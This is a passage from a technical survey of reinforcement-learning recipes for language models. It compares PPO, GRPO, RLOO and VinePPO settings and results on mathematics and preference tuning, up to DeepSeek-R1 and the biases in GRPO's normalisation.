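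In human evaluations on harmful English prompts, PPO-max won 62 percent of comparisons with the supervised model and lost 5 percent. On English prompts that called for helpfulness, it won 44 percent and lost 30 percent. With GPT-4 as the judge, it also reduced losses to ChatGPT on harmful prompts from 45 to 24 percent in English and from 37 to 29 percent in Chinese. The whole procedure therefore improved on supervised training, but these comparisons don't measure its improvement over a well-tuned ordinary PPO, because the team trained only the supervised models as baselines. The evidence for the individual tricks consists of training curves, mostly from short runs on part of the Chinese data. The researchers say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

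### From OpenAI's code to open-source trainers

The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL descends directly from this work, and its documentation lists both of OpenAI's codebases and both Hugging Face reproductions as references. An earlier version of its configuration still resembled the one for the 2019 style tasks, with a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ and an adaptive KL controller set to a target of 6 nats. The current configuration closely follows the 2024 reproduction, including a default response length of 53 tokens. That default is the length of the longest reference summary in the TL;DR training data, measured with Pythia's tokenizer, so anyone who trains a chat model with TRL has to change it.

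The next table compares the published recipes with current defaults. The TRL values are from Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, and the values for the verl library are from its *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of settings.

| Setting | 2019 code | 2020 recipe, as reproduced | InstructGPT (2022) | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lambda | library default | 0.95 | not published | 0.95 | 1 |
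| Policy clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value clipping | yes | 0.2 | not published | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty in the reward | fixed or adaptive | fixed, 0.05 | fixed, 0.02 | fixed, 0.05 | off |
| Reward whitening | on | optional | not published | off | no such setting |
| Epochs per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning rate | falls to zero | falls linearly | constant after warmup | falls linearly | constant |

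Gamma and the policy clip range have not changed since 2019. In most other respects, TRL keeps the summarization recipe, while verl is closer to InstructGPT, with a single epoch and a constant learning rate. TRL samples at a temperature of 0.7, while verl uses 1, as InstructGPT did. The lambda in verl is 1 instead of 0.95, which matters more as responses get longer.

The value clip ranges seem to differ more in effect than they do in the table, because they apply to rewards on different scales. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a range of 0.5 lets the value network's prediction cross the whole scale in two iterations. TRL's range of 0.2 is much tighter relative to reward-model scores, which can exceed 4.

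The libraries also differ in their intended use. TRL's PPO trainer requires a reward model, so it is mainly a tool for preference tuning. Hugging Face has moved it to a part of the library labeled experimental. verl supports both preference tuning and reasoning training. Its *Config Explanation* describes mathematics examples in which a program computes the reward, and another example that uses a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward model is off by default, and verl loads a reference model only if the user turns on a KL penalty, so a default PPO run needs only the policy and value networks instead of the usual four. The page gives the KL coefficient as 0.005 in one place and 0.001 in another, but the coefficient has no effect unless the penalty is on.

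OpenRLHF, another open-source library, can also serve both purposes. Its *Common CLI Options* lists separate settings for the policy, value network, reference model and reward model. The KL options include an initial coefficient, a target and a horizon, the same three settings that control the adaptive penalty in OpenAI's 2019 code. OpenRLHF can request rewards from a remote address, where a program might check answers, instead of using a local reward model. It can also train on tasks with several turns.

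## PPO with checked answers: mathematics before 2025

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check whether a response is correct, so PPO doesn't need a reward model to score it. Between late 2023 and late 2024, several research groups kept the PPO loop from human-feedback training and either replaced the reward model with such a check or used checks to train a new kind of reward model. They mostly used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems from school competitions. Both sets are now far too easy for current models, so these studies matter mainly for what they found about the PPO recipe.

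### What a check removes and what it leaves

Human-feedback recipes have to keep the policy's text close to the reward model's training data, because the scores become unreliable far from that data and PPO exploits their errors. An answer check isn't trained on data, so it scores a correct answer the same way however unusual the text before it, and nobody has to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. It also frees the memory that the reward model would occupy.

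But the reward is still a single number for the whole response. The check also covers only the final answer, so a wrong argument that ends in the right answer earns the full reward.

### ReFT: the check replaces the reward model

In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance tried the simplest version of PPO with checked answers. They first trained Galactica-6.7B and CodeLLAMA-7B, usually for two epochs, on worked solutions written by GPT-3.5, and then ran PPO on the same questions. The solutions were either ordinary text or short Python programs whose output was the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong but numeric answer 0.1, and a response with no readable answer 0.

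The value function was a head on the policy network, as in 2019. The KL coefficient was 0.05 for text and 0.01 for programs. For GAE, the paper gives lambda as 1 and gamma as 0.95, but it describes lambda as the discount on rewards, which is normally gamma's role, so the two values may be swapped. Their product is 0.95 either way, so the final reward has little direct effect on the early tokens of a long solution.

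The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. Online self-training also samples new solutions throughout training, but it keeps only the correct ones and trains the model on them with ordinary supervised learning.

| Model and format | Supervised training | Online self-training | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, text | 42.7 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| Galactica, programs | 58.8 | 62.9 | 68.9 |
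| CodeLLAMA, text | 43.6 | 44.7 | 53.3 |
| CodeLLAMA, programs | 63.7 | 67.9 | 75.3 |

ReFT's lead over self-training suggests that wrong solutions are also useful for learning, although self-training also differed in having no KL penalty. ReFT needed that penalty even though there was no reward model to exploit. When Luong and colleagues set its coefficient to 0, accuracy fell to zero. Using a separate value network barely changed the final accuracy (75.2 percent, compared with 75.3 for the shared one) but roughly doubled the memory and computation.

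The check could also reward faulty reasoning. On multiple-choice problems from the MathQA dataset, with solutions written in text, ReFT barely improved Galactica's score, from 58.07 to 58.13 percent, although CodeLLAMA gained four points. The policy always chose one of five options, so it could be right by luck. In one sample, it calculated the area of a rhombus as 172 cm² but then chose the correct option, 198 cm², so PPO reinforced the faulty calculation. When the researchers removed the options and asked for a numerical answer, ReFT raised Galactica's score from 40.1 to 45.2 percent.

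### PPO against expert iteration

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO was worth its complexity. The main alternative was expert iteration. In each round, the model sampled 96 solutions to each question, and supervised training on the distinct correct ones produced the next model. The rounds continued until accuracy stopped rising.

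They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To save memory, the value function shared the policy's lower layers but had its own branch of four transformer layers. They blocked the branch's gradients from reaching the shared layers because the value updates otherwise interfered with the policy, much as Stiennon and colleagues had feared in 2020. A KL coefficient of 0.05 was critical for preventing collapse after the first hundred or so updates. The paper does not give values for lambda or gamma.

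These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved on the first attempt. The learned score comes from a network trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct.

| Method | 7B, supervised start | 13B, supervised start | 7B, no supervised start | 13B, no supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41 | 48 | 5 | 3 |
| PPO with an answer check | 44 | 51 | 32 | 41 |
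| PPO with a learned score | 46 | 51 | 29 | 38 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 31 | 40 |

PPO improved on supervised training, but the simpler method did as well as PPO or better. The learned score helped one model slightly and hurt two others.

With 96 attempts per question, however, a 7B model with half the usual supervised training solved 76 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for PPO and 80 percent for expert iteration. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to produce a correct solution at the first attempt, and had taught it few new ones. Havrilla and colleagues attributed this to a lack of exploration, since every method drew on solutions that the starting model could already write.

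This seems to conflict with ReFT, which clearly beat expert iteration with CodeLLAMA, but that version of expert iteration had only one round of sampling. The amount of training may also explain part of the difference. Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs reached their best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts, whereas ReFT went through its training questions 300 times, which is more than 2 million rollouts on GSM8K even at one response per question.

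### Math-Shepherd: a reward for every step

Rewarding each step of a solution would make the signal less sparse, but paying people to judge steps is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes how to get these judgments by checking final answers instead. A 7B model writes eight completions from each step of a sampled solution, and the step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the correct answer. For example, if three completions succeed after the second step and none succeed after the third, the second step counts as good and the third as bad.

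A Mistral-7B network then learned to predict these labels, and PPO used its score as a reward at the end of every step. The reward was again a learned score, although no person had supplied the labels. The policies were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, both already trained with supervision on MetaMATH, a large set of mathematics problems with solutions. The KL coefficient was 0.04. The paper does not report the GAE settings or how the value network was initialized.

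| Method | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| PPO, one learned score per solution | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, a learned score for every step | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards beat a single learned score in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The study did not run PPO with the answer check itself as the reward, so it doesn't show that step rewards are better than a plain check. Havrilla and colleagues tested both and found no benefit from rewarding intermediate steps.

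After PPO, the learned step scores were also no longer better than a majority vote at choosing among solutions. Before PPO, picking the best of 256 solutions to each MATH problem by step scores gave 37.3 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the vote. Afterward, the step scores gave 41.1 percent and the vote 42.3 percent. The researchers think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy, an old problem with learned rewards. An answer check doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves.

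### Tülu 3: checked answers after preference tuning

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used checked answers in one stage of training a general assistant. They first trained Llama 3.1 models on example responses, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. The last stage, which they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, used PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from GSM8K and MATH, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check.

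The team had also tried PPO for the preference stage, but it scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. The team used DPO for this stage, the job for which OpenAI had first used PPO on language models, and used PPO for the tasks with checkable answers.

The PPO stage kept most of the human-feedback recipe, including the KL penalty. The team followed Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction, with a gamma of 1, a lambda of 0.95, a clip range of 0.2, four epochs per batch, whitened advantages and no dropout. A correct response received a reward of 10, and one that never ended received −10. The KL coefficient was 0.05 for the 8B model. For the 70B model, the paper lists 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another.

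The reward model was still used to initialize the value network. In tests on GSM8K, this gave better results than starting from the DPO model, both on GSM8K and on average across all tests. Researchers from Fudan and ByteDance had found little difference between similar starting points in 2023, but their policy was learning from a reward model. Adding the reward model's score to the answer check made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K scores. The release lists a single 8B reward model for all three policy sizes, so the 405B policy apparently had a value network about a fiftieth of its own size.

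The table gives scores before and after the PPO stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and the average covers all the tests.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

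The gains on the targeted skills are modest, and other scores changed little. The largest gain, on MATH at 405B, partly reverses a drop during DPO, before which the model had scored 63.4. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. Lambert and colleagues also found that weaker KL penalties usually led to more drift and lower average scores. An exact check prevents the policy from exploiting a learned reward model, but it measures only the skill it checks, and the policy can get worse at others.

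### How the settings compare

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) searched more widely for good PPO settings because they wanted a strong baseline for a new method. They varied lambda, the KL coefficient, the batch size, the number of epochs and the sampling temperature. The next table compares their choices with the others.

| Study | Reward for a correct answer | KL coefficient | Gamma | Lambda | Value function |
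|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | 1 | 0.01 or 0.05 | 0.95 as printed | 1 as printed | head on the policy |
| Havrilla and colleagues | 1 | 0.05 | not stated | not stated | four-layer branch on the policy |
| *Math-Shepherd* | learned score for each step | 0.04 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Lambert and colleagues, 8B | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | separate, from a reward model |
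| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | separate, probably from the supervised policy |

The KL coefficients differ more than they appear to, because the rewards have different scales. At a KL of 20 nats, a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 1 point, which is the whole reward for a correct answer in Havrilla and colleagues' setup but a tenth of it in Tülu 3. With Kazemnejad and colleagues' coefficient, the penalty at the same KL is a five-hundredth of the reward. Their runs show that a policy can train stably with almost no penalty, at least when it starts from supervised training on the same kind of problem.

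The search over lambda ran from 0.95 to 1, and 1 worked best, so the value network served only as a baseline.

### VinePPO: how wrong the value network was

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the value network's predictions with the policy's actual chance of finishing a solution correctly. They cut solutions off after each reasoning step, had the policy write 256 continuations from that point, and counted the share that reached the right answer. The standard error of these shares is at most about 3 percentage points, so they are a good approximation of the true values.

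For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, the value network's predictions were often far off. It gave high values to some solutions that were almost sure to fail and low values to some that were almost sure to succeed. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to only about 65 percent by the end of training. Errors also grew toward the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the network had memorized typical openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed.

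The network was even worse at comparing steps. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and tested whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20 percent expected by chance.

Explained variance, a standard measure of a value network's quality, had not revealed any weakness. It is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions capture, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained network. One possible explanation is that a network can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't rank different steps within one problem.

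VinePPO removes the value network and estimates values by sampling. At each step of a solution, the current policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value. The advantage of a step is the change in this value, and every token in the step receives it. In one example, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). One step proposed computing f(4) instead of solving f(x) = 4. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step, and the later steps, which only carried out the mistaken plan, had advantages of zero.

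An estimate from nine samples is unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of up to 17 percentage points. VinePPO solved more test problems than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods with both models and on both datasets. All other settings were the same as in the PPO baseline, so the gain over PPO comes from better value estimates. The table shows how much computing VinePPO needed on MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
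|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time to match it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The extra sampling saved time overall in these runs, although the smaller model's average step times imply a speedup of about 1.9 times instead of 3. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory that a 7B value network and its optimizer need.

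These solutions had at most 1,024 tokens, and the amount of extra text to generate rises steeply with length. For a solution with ten equal steps, nine continuations from the start of each step add about as much text as 50 complete solutions. A solution with a hundred steps of the same size has ten times as many starting points and continuations about ten times as long, so it needs roughly 90 times as much extra text. Later work on long reasoning mostly used other methods. GRPO dropped the value network, while VC-PPO and VAPO kept it and, according to *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), computed GAE separately for the policy and the value network.

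### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

OpenAI published its human-feedback recipes in detail but has said much less about its reasoning models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, describes a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches the model to use its chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. In a talk the following month, OpenAI researchers described behaviors that resulted from the training, including splitting a problem into smaller steps and correcting errors. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's paper on o1 and its successor o3, also attributes the gains to more computation during training and use.

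None of this shows whether the algorithm is a form of PPO, whether it has a value network, or how it divides credit among thousands of tokens. OpenAI also announced reinforcement fine-tuning, a service for customizing its reasoning models, but as of January 2025 it had not fully released the technical details, according to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The service is different from the similarly named ReFT. *OpenRFT* (2024) explains that ReFT teaches an ordinary model to reason, whereas OpenAI's method adapts a model that already can. The public evidence on PPO for reasoning therefore comes mainly from open work, which can't show which parts of the old recipe OpenAI kept.

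## DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1: removing the value network

VinePPO assigned credit to each step without a value network, but it needed many extra samples from the middle of each solution. Earlier in 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had introduced a replacement that required less computation. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several complete responses to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1.

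### GRPO as an edit of PPO

GRPO keeps PPO's sampling loop and clipped objective. These are the differences:

| Part of the recipe | PPO with human feedback | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt in a batch | usually one | a group, often 8 to 64 |
| Baseline | the value network's prediction at each token | the group's mean reward |
| Scaling of advantages | often whitening across a minibatch | division by the group's standard deviation |
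| Credit within a response | a separate advantage for each token | the same advantage for every token |
| Probability ratio and clip | for each token | unchanged |
| KL penalty | part of the reward | a separate term in the loss |
| Networks in training | policy and value network | policy only |

For one question with $G$ responses, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \left(L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}\right), \qquad A_i=(r_i-m)/s$$

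Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $L^{\text{CLIP}}_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped objective for token $t$, with $A_i$ as the advantage. The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a question, and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

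| Responses | Reward | Reward minus the mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Each correct response gets three times the weight of a wrong one, and the eight advantages add up to zero. PyTorch's default variance formula would give advantages of 1.62 for correct responses and −0.54 for wrong ones.

The main drawback of removing the value network is that GRPO gives every part of a response the same credit. If a correct solution contains a mistake that it later corrects, GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. How much this matters depends on how accurate the value network would have been. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, for most of training, PPO's value network was little better than chance at ranking possible next steps, so GRPO may lose little useful information.

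GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal, because every advantage is zero. This happens often on very hard or very easy questions. If the policy solves a question 5 percent of the time, all responses are wrong in 66 percent of groups of 8, 44 percent of groups of 16, and 4 percent of groups of 64. A value network would not help much here, because an accurate one would predict a reward of 0.05 and give the wrong responses advantages of only about −0.05.

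### The KL penalty in the loss

Earlier PPO recipes subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so it becomes part of the advantages. Shao and colleagues put it directly in the loss to keep the advantages simple. They also estimated the divergence with a different formula:

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

For tokens sampled from the policy, the average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ is 1, so this estimate has the same mean as the plain log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Unlike the log-ratio, it is never negative for a single token. In the example from the 2019 code, the log-ratio was 0.635 for "would" and −0.332 for the comma. The new estimate is 0.165 for "would" and 0.062 for the comma.

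An unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can have a biased gradient. Differentiating $D$ gives each token a weight of $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, but the correct weight is the log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two are close when the models nearly agree, but if the policy makes a token ten times as likely as the reference model does, GRPO's weight is 0.9 and the log-ratio is 2.3. If it makes the token a tenth as likely, the weights are −9 and −2.3. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's gradient resembles that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Moving the same formula into the reward does not remove the bias.

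*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out a related problem, which is that GRPO multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio but does not do the same for $D$. When PPO or GRPO updates several times on one batch, the tokens come from the old policy, so an estimate for the current policy should multiply $D$ by this ratio. Doing so would also correct the gradient, because when the ratio is 1, differentiating the product gives a weight of exactly the log-ratio.

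### DeepSeekMath's reasons and results

Shao and colleagues objected to the memory and computation the value network required. They also thought it was hard to train the network to make accurate predictions at every token when the reward model scores only the last one. They argued that comparing responses to the same question suits reward models, which are usually trained on such comparisons.

DeepSeekMath further trained DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. The reward was still a learned score, with training labels that came from checking final answers, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The policy took only one gradient step on each batch, so the clip had no effect.

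| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The gains on the two Chinese tests are as large as those on GSM8K and MATH, even though none of the GRPO training questions came from the Chinese tests. These results do not show that GRPO is better than PPO, because Shao and colleagues did not train the same model with PPO. On a 1.3B model, they compared GRPO with online self-training, which learns only from correct solutions. GRPO did better, perhaps because it also learns from wrong solutions and gives larger weights to higher scores.

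The same experiments tested a way to restore some differences in credit between the tokens of a response. A reward model scored every step, and the researchers normalized these scores across all steps of all responses in the group. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores of its step and all later steps. For example, if three steps have normalized scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8, their tokens get advantages of 1.3, 0.3 and 0.8. This version outperformed GRPO with one score per response, but it needs a reward model that can score individual steps.

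GRPO made the 7B model's majority vote over several samples more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent instead of improving the model's fundamental abilities. Havrilla and colleagues found a similar result with PPO and expert iteration, so the pattern was not specific to GRPO. Shao and colleagues suggested that their result may have come from using an ordinary sampling method and only questions from the earlier supervised training.

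### Plain REINFORCE for preference tuning

In the same month, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) at Cohere argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO was unnecessarily complicated for preference tuning too. They went back to REINFORCE and treated the whole response as one action. Their simplest version subtracts the average of all rewards seen so far in training from each response's reward. Their better version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

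In the example with two correct responses out of eight, a correct response has one correct response among the other seven, so its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is 0.857. A wrong response has two, so its baseline is 2/7 and its advantage is −0.286. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation would give 0.75 and −0.25, both smaller by a factor of 7/8. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the advantages under the two baselines always differ by such a constant factor. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this factor, so including a response's own reward in the group mean does no harm, even though a baseline is supposed to be independent of the response it evaluates.

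Ahmadian and colleagues argue mainly that a pretrained language model has less need for a value network than the policies PPO was designed for. Those policies start with random weights, so their gradients are noisy and one bad update can ruin them. After pretraining and supervised training, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position. The variance is therefore lower, and it makes little sense to accept bias from a value network to reduce it further.

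They tested this by running PPO with lambda set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A higher lambda always gave a higher reward. The clip affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and removing it did not hurt. The next table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to the reference responses. In the table, "policy gradient" means PPO with a lambda of 1 and without the clip or the probability ratio.

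| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | Anthropic data, Pythia 6.9B | Anthropic data, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE did at least as well as the version with a separate advantage for each token, so per-token credit brought no measurable benefit here. The gap to PPO is less convincing because PPO's responses on the Anthropic data averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. This suggests that the PPO run had converged to a poor strategy and that better settings might have helped. Ahmadian and colleagues also relied on an AI judge and did not study over-optimization of the reward model.

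The argument about starting points also applies to reasoning models, but the experiments used short responses. Variance can grow with response length, so the results don't show that REINFORCE would remain stable over thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's work on R1 is better evidence on that question.

### DeepSeek-R1: rewards and settings

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, without supervised examples of reasoning. R1 went through several more stages to make its output readable and the model useful as an assistant.

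R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the final answer or ran tests on the code, and the other checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned rewards for reasoning because, in their experience, the policy exploits them during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model would also have taken more computation.

| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
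|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeekMath-Instruct, 7B | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B |
| Reward | learned score | rules |
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum response length | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 |

A value network as large as R1-Zero's policy would have needed about 10.7 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, the estimate used for the earlier recipes. Each round of training used 8,192 sampled responses, split into 16 minibatches for a single epoch. Training took 10,400 gradient steps and used about 5.3 million responses, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's PPO run.

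Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The KL penalty therefore limited how fast R1-Zero could change, but not how far it could eventually move from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

They also gave a new reason for keeping the penalty out of the reward. In PPO, the penalty in the reward adds up over all tokens, so it can discourage long responses. With an average drift of 0.01 nats per token and a coefficient of 0.05, a response of 500 tokens loses 0.25 points and one of 10,000 tokens loses 5, far more than a correct answer earns. A penalty in the loss does not discourage long responses in this way because it does not enter the advantages.

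The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives a clip setting of 10, instead of the usual 0.2, for the model's first reinforcement learning stage. This puts the limits on the probability ratio at −9 and 11. The ratio is never negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and PPO's objective stops raising a good token's probability only when the token has become more than 11 times as likely as when it was sampled. Guo and colleagues report that a lower setting cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

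### DeepSeek-R1: results

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking a majority vote over 16 responses raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The responses also grew much longer. Both accuracy and length jumped when the researchers doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200. Words associated with checking and correction, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

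Some of this behavior existed before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. When Liu and colleagues tested it, it already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often, but on nearly half of the questions they examined, its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

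R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers therefore trained R1 first on a few thousand readable examples, then with GRPO, then on a larger supervised dataset, and finally with GRPO again. They added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance on coding. The table shows a few scores across these stages. ArenaHard measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers.

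| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | After first GRPO stage | After second supervised stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first GRPO stage recovered most of the loss on AIME but did little for general assistance. The final stage improved general assistance most, using learned reward models for helpfulness and safety alongside the rule-based rewards. As in earlier work with learned rewards, longer training kept raising the helpfulness score while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. The researchers therefore used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

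Many of these details were not public at first. *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that teams trying to replicate it lacked the training data and settings. The version later published in Nature disclosed more, including that, at $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000. That excludes about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

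### DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO

The supplement to the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO for training DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16B model that uses 2.4B parameters per token, on MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with lambda at 0.95 but nearly matched it with lambda at 1.

This makes sense because, with a lambda of 1, both methods subtract a baseline from the observed final reward and differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. The result also agrees with the lambda tests by Ahmadian and colleagues and by Kazemnejad and colleagues, although those used different models and tasks.

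DeepSeek's case for GRPO is therefore mostly that it takes fewer resources. PPO needed tuning to do about as well, and it also needed a second large network. DeepSeek adds in the supplement that value prediction is especially hard in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The experiment also covers only one task and one fairly small model, so it can't show which method is better at R1's scale.

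### Biases from dividing by length and standard deviation

Liu and colleagues showed that both of GRPO's divisions bias training. The division by response length spreads a response's advantage over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.00116 per token if it has 500 tokens, but −0.000116 if it has 5,000. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and it favors short answers among correct ones.

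The division by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The effect for groups of eight is as follows:

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Correct, without the division | Wrong, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
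| 7 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

In a group of eight responses, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies advantages by about 3 when one or seven are correct, and by 2 when four are. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get about 50 percent more weight than medium ones. In a group of 64, a question with one correct response gets about four times the weight of a question with half its responses correct. Whitening across a whole batch, as in PPO, does not have this effect because it divides all advantages by the same number.

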